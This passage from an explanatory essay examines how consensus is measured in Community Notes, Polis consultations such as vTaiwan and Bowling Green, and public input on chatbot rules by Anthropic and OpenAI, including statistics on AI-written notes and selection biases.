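Oddly, the shrinkage also means that an extra helpful rating can push a note below the threshold. Suppose Note 3 had enough ratings to stand at exactly 0.40, and one more person on the left, slightly more lenient than average (i_u = 0.1), marked it helpful. Subtracting the baseline, the leniency and the viewpoint match leaves a contribution of 1 − 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.3. That is below the note's current average, so the note falls below the threshold.

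Laprevotte proposes a rule based on dominance that avoids this. It describes each note by eight measures, four for each of the two camps: strength of support, strength of opposition, number of ratings, and number of raters with strong viewpoints. A note qualifies if it does at least as well on all eight as several notes that X has already published, subject to some safeguards. In a replay of 857,256 notes, the rule accepted 75.4% of those that X had displayed and added 35,945 others. Raters sampled from the population graded the additions about as highly as the notes that only X's method published. Because the rule compares support by camp and not by individual, a note can dominate another on all eight measures and still displease many people.

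### Politics and other topics

R Street Institute sorted notes from September 2025 to March 2026 by keywords and calculated what share X displayed.

| Topic | Notes by people | Notes by AI |
|---|---|---|
| All notes | 8.9% | 18.0% |
| Politics | 5.7% | 15.8% |
| War and conflict | 7.1% | 13.2% |
| Celebrities and entertainment | 11.2% | 22.2% |
| Satire and jokes | 6.6% | 25.9% |

Human notes about celebrities were about twice as likely to appear as those about politics. *Request a Note* (2025) also finds that notes on political and scientific posts get lower helpfulness scores. The spatial model probably explains this, since *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) reports that ratings on non-political posts show much less ideological bias.

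Agreement can also fade after X displays a note. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30.2% of displayed notes later lost that status, more often when they were about politics or health. This may be because early raters are not typical of later ones. A count of notes that ever reached the standard therefore overstates how many keep it.

### Notes written by AI

X has let outside developers submit AI-written notes since September 2025. Columbia Journalism Review found early on that eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of the notes visible each day. By May 2026, according to the news site Indicator, eight accounts wrote half. In June 2026, X's own program, the Community Writer, produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those rated helpful. Miller and colleagues report that the daily number of helpful notes rose by 86% in the first year of AI writing. The number of displayed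 notes can grow while the share of proposed notes that are displayed falls, because the number of proposals has grown too.

These figures imply that a note by the Community Writer was about 1.6 times as likely to be rated helpful as a note by anyone else. But the program is selective. It predicts which posts could earn a helpful note, discards weak drafts, and deletes notes that start badly. In X's largest feed for AI writers, it submitted notes on 8,981 of 682,889 posts (1.3%) in four weeks, and 946 of those posts earned a helpful note. A writer that avoids posts people would probably disagree on can have a good success rate without resolving any more disagreements.

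Li and Bakker (2026) give better evidence about the notes themselves in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. They compared the 1,614 notes their AI writer published on X over three months with 1,332 notes people wrote on the same set of posts. The table shows the average share of helpful ratings per note.

| Raters | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% |
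| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% |

All three groups rated the AI notes higher on average, so the AI notes would strictly dominate if each group were one person. But after Li and Bakker adjusted for differences among individual notes and among raters, the AI notes led by about ten percentage points among neutral and left-leaning raters and by only about one point among right-leaning raters. Estimates from another of their models, which lets the lead vary smoothly with viewpoint, imply that the lead disappears at about 0.55 on the right and that people further right prefer the human notes. The exact crossing point depends on the shape of the curve they assumed.

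Some raters judged both an AI note and a human note on the same post, which gives direct evidence about individual preferences. In 21,978 such comparisons, the rater gave both notes the same rating 71.0% of the time, preferred the AI note 15.8% of the time and the human note 13.2% of the time. Two raters chosen independently would have opposite preferences in only about 4% of cases. Among ten independent raters, one note would weakly dominate the other about 36% of the time, but all ten would practically never prefer the same note. Ties are common partly because the rating scale has only three levels, too few to record a slight preference.

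Raters' comments suggest that the AI notes gained by seeming fairer and better sourced. On posts with both kinds of note, critical raters called the AI notes argumentative or biased less often (15.4% against 22.3%), and favourable raters praised their sources more often. Li and Bakker had asked their system to draw on sources from across the political spectrum, which may explain the contrast with the survey in which Americans saw political slant in many chatbot answers. Critical raters were also more likely to call the AI notes unnecessary (36.6% against 25.7%), an objection that better sources would not resolve. R Street Institute gives examples of AI notes that were accurate but corrected a joke.

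AI can also merge existing notes. In the Supernotes experiment, a language model drafted combined versions of the notes on a post, and a second model, trained on past ratings, predicted which draft would appeal most to a varied group of raters. The design resembles the Habermas Machine but starts from notes instead of opinions. Recruited participants preferred the merged note to the best existing one about 75% of the time. At that rate, five people choosing independently would all prefer the merged note about 24% of the time. The experiment did not test merged notes on X itself, where raters can ignore a note or reject it as unnecessary.

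### Polis

Community Notes places people along a continuous line, whereas Polis, an open-source program for public consultations, sorts them into groups that vote alike. Participants write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's. They can't reply to statements, which prevents arguments but also keeps them from asking what an author meant. Wojcik and colleagues describe how Polis then promotes statements with high "group-informed consensus".

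To calculate this measure, Polis first estimates the rate of agreement in each group. If N members of a group have voted on a statement and A of them agreed, the estimate is

(A + 1) / (N + 2).

The added numbers keep a few early votes from counting too much. If all three votes so far are in favour, the estimate is 80% instead of 100%. Polis then multiplies the estimates of all the groups to get the chance that people drawn at random, one from each group, would all agree with the statement.

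Suppose there are two groups, and 98 people in each have voted on two statements.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Product | Lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 89 agree (90%) | 49 agree (50%) | 0.45 | 50% |
| Statement Y | 64 agree (65%) | 64 agree (65%) | 0.42 | 65% |

Polis puts X first. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), which describes a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, discusses a simpler measure that ranks statements by their lowest rate of agreement in any group. That measure puts Y first. Both measures rank one statement above another if it has a higher rate of agreement in every group, because its product and minimum are then both higher.

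The product can't be compared between consultations with different numbers of groups. If 80% of each group supports a statement, it scores 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five. A small group also counts as much as a large one. This protects minorities that the program detects, but not those it has placed inside a larger group.

### Taiwan and Bowling Green

The best-known use of Polis was in 2015, when vTaiwan, a project that connects Taiwan's government with citizens, asked people how to regulate the ride-hailing company Uber. Participants split into supporters and opponents of Uber, but about 95% agreed that the government should use the dispute to press taxi companies to offer service as good as Uber's. A handful of statements, including this one, had very wide support and shaped later talks between officials and the companies.

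That statement describes something both sides wanted, much like the staff training that employers and employees both favoured without realising they agreed. It doesn't address whether Uber should be allowed to operate, the question that had divided people. The government could act on the agreement, but it still had to set terms for Uber that would make somebody lose out.

A much larger consultation took place in Bowling Green, Kentucky, in early 2025. Local leaders asked residents what they wanted for the area over the next 25 years, and Jigsaw, a unit of Google, provided AI tools to sort and summarise the answers. Nearly 8,000 people cast more than a million votes on about 4,000 statements. At least 80% of voters agreed on 2,370 of the statements, or roughly 60%. One popular idea was to bring in more medical specialists so residents would not have to travel for treatment.

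Each person voted on about 130 statements on average, and each statement received about 250 votes. A statement could therefore reach 80% agreement even though 50 people did not agree with it. If ten residents each had an independent 80% chance of agreeing with a statement, all ten would agree 11% of the time.

The 60% in Bowling Green and the 9% on X are not comparable measures of how readily people agree, because the proposals and the counting rules differed. In Bowling Green, residents proposed improvements to their own town, and the organisers counted every statement above a fixed level of support. On X, people proposed corrections to posts that somebody already considered misleading, and a penalty held back notes with few ratings.

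### Rules for AI itself

Developers have used similar methods to ask the public how chatbots should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran a consultation called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans, chosen to resemble the adult population, used Polis to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

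Polis found two opinion groups, but most statements had high agreement in both. The organisers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, merged similar ideas, and turned the best-supported ones into a "constitution" of about 75 principles for training a model. Because of the merging, 75 out of 1,127 is not the share of statements that both groups supported. About half of the constitution's content overlapped with the principles Anthropic had written itself.

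Some of the rejected statements show a conflict of values. One would have required the AI to put the common good above individual rights, and another to put individual liberty above collective welfare. Both statements divided the two groups, so neither made it into the constitution. Leaving both out avoids a rule that half the public dislikes, but the model will still have to answer requests in which the two values conflict.

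A principle for a chatbot can win wide support by being vague, just as the sentence "the wage should be fair" can. OpenAI partly avoided this problem by asking people about answers instead of rules. For *Collective alignment* (2025), the company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each person ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 requests, which were chosen because people might reasonably differ about the ideal response. Three of the answers covered a range of realistic opinions on how to respond, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth in its usual way.

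OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models. On average, participants agreed with this model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, expressing uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mainly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

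An 80% rate of agreement with the model's fixed ranking is only a rough guide to how often people agree with each other. If the figure refers to choices between two answers, two people who each match the model 80% of the time could agree with each other anywhere from 60% to 100% of the time. They would agree 68% of the time if their departures from the model were independent. The model's earlier training may also have contributed to the agreement, since OpenAI acknowledges that it included data about human preferences.

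OpenAI turned the largest gaps into proposals to change the Spec. It adopted some, deferred some and set others aside because of principle or feasibility. The company did not ask participants whether they supported the final wording, so the adopted changes are its interpretation of what people wanted. It says its data contain disagreements "where no single default will satisfy everyone", which it left for later research.

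### Who votes, and on what

People choose whether to take part in most of these systems, and that alone can create apparent agreement. If a town is evenly divided over an idea but supporters are four times as likely to vote as opponents, the result will be 80% in favour. Anthropic and its partner reduced this problem by recruiting a sample that resembled the population. OpenAI recruited people from many countries but required them to read English.

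On Community Notes, people also choose which notes to rate, and Wojcik and colleagues cite evidence that raters tend to pick content from their political opponents. Some raters have a reason to mislead the algorithm. Laprevotte cites simulations in which a coordinated 5% to 20% of raters could suppress helpful notes. Laprevotte also cites work showing that people can make their accounts appear to come from different camps, so apparent agreement between opponents can come from people on the same side.

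The choice of statements can matter as much as the choice of people. A consultation might cover 50 ideas that everyone likes and 50 that divide people. If participants submit each popular idea in ten slightly different versions and each divisive one once, 91% of the statements will have wide support, even though only half of the ideas do. Moderators can remove obvious duplicates, but "fix the roads" and "repair potholes faster" may both remain. Community Notes has the opposite bias, because disputed posts attract more notes than posts that nobody doubts.

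Voting on statements separately also hides conflicts between them. If 80% of residents want lower taxes and 80% want more spending on parks, at least 60% want both. They may disagree about which to give up when the town can't afford both, and counting votes for each statement won't show that. OpenAI lists the same weakness, since its participants judged answers without weighing one principle against another.

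Even honest and representative approval from two camps can hide a conflict, because the camps may not be the groups that disagree. X's algorithm uses a single dimension of viewpoint. Wojcik and colleagues found that a second dimension hardly improved its predictions on the early data, and *Two Fault Lines* reports that X expects to add more as the data grow. Suppose that 70% of raters on the left and 70% on the right find a note about a religious custom helpful, and that the raters who object are exactly those who belong to that religion. With a baseline of 0.3 and plenty of ratings, the note reaches exactly 0.40. Its viewpoint is zero, so the algorithm treats it as a note that hardly divides people, although every rater from that religion rejects it.
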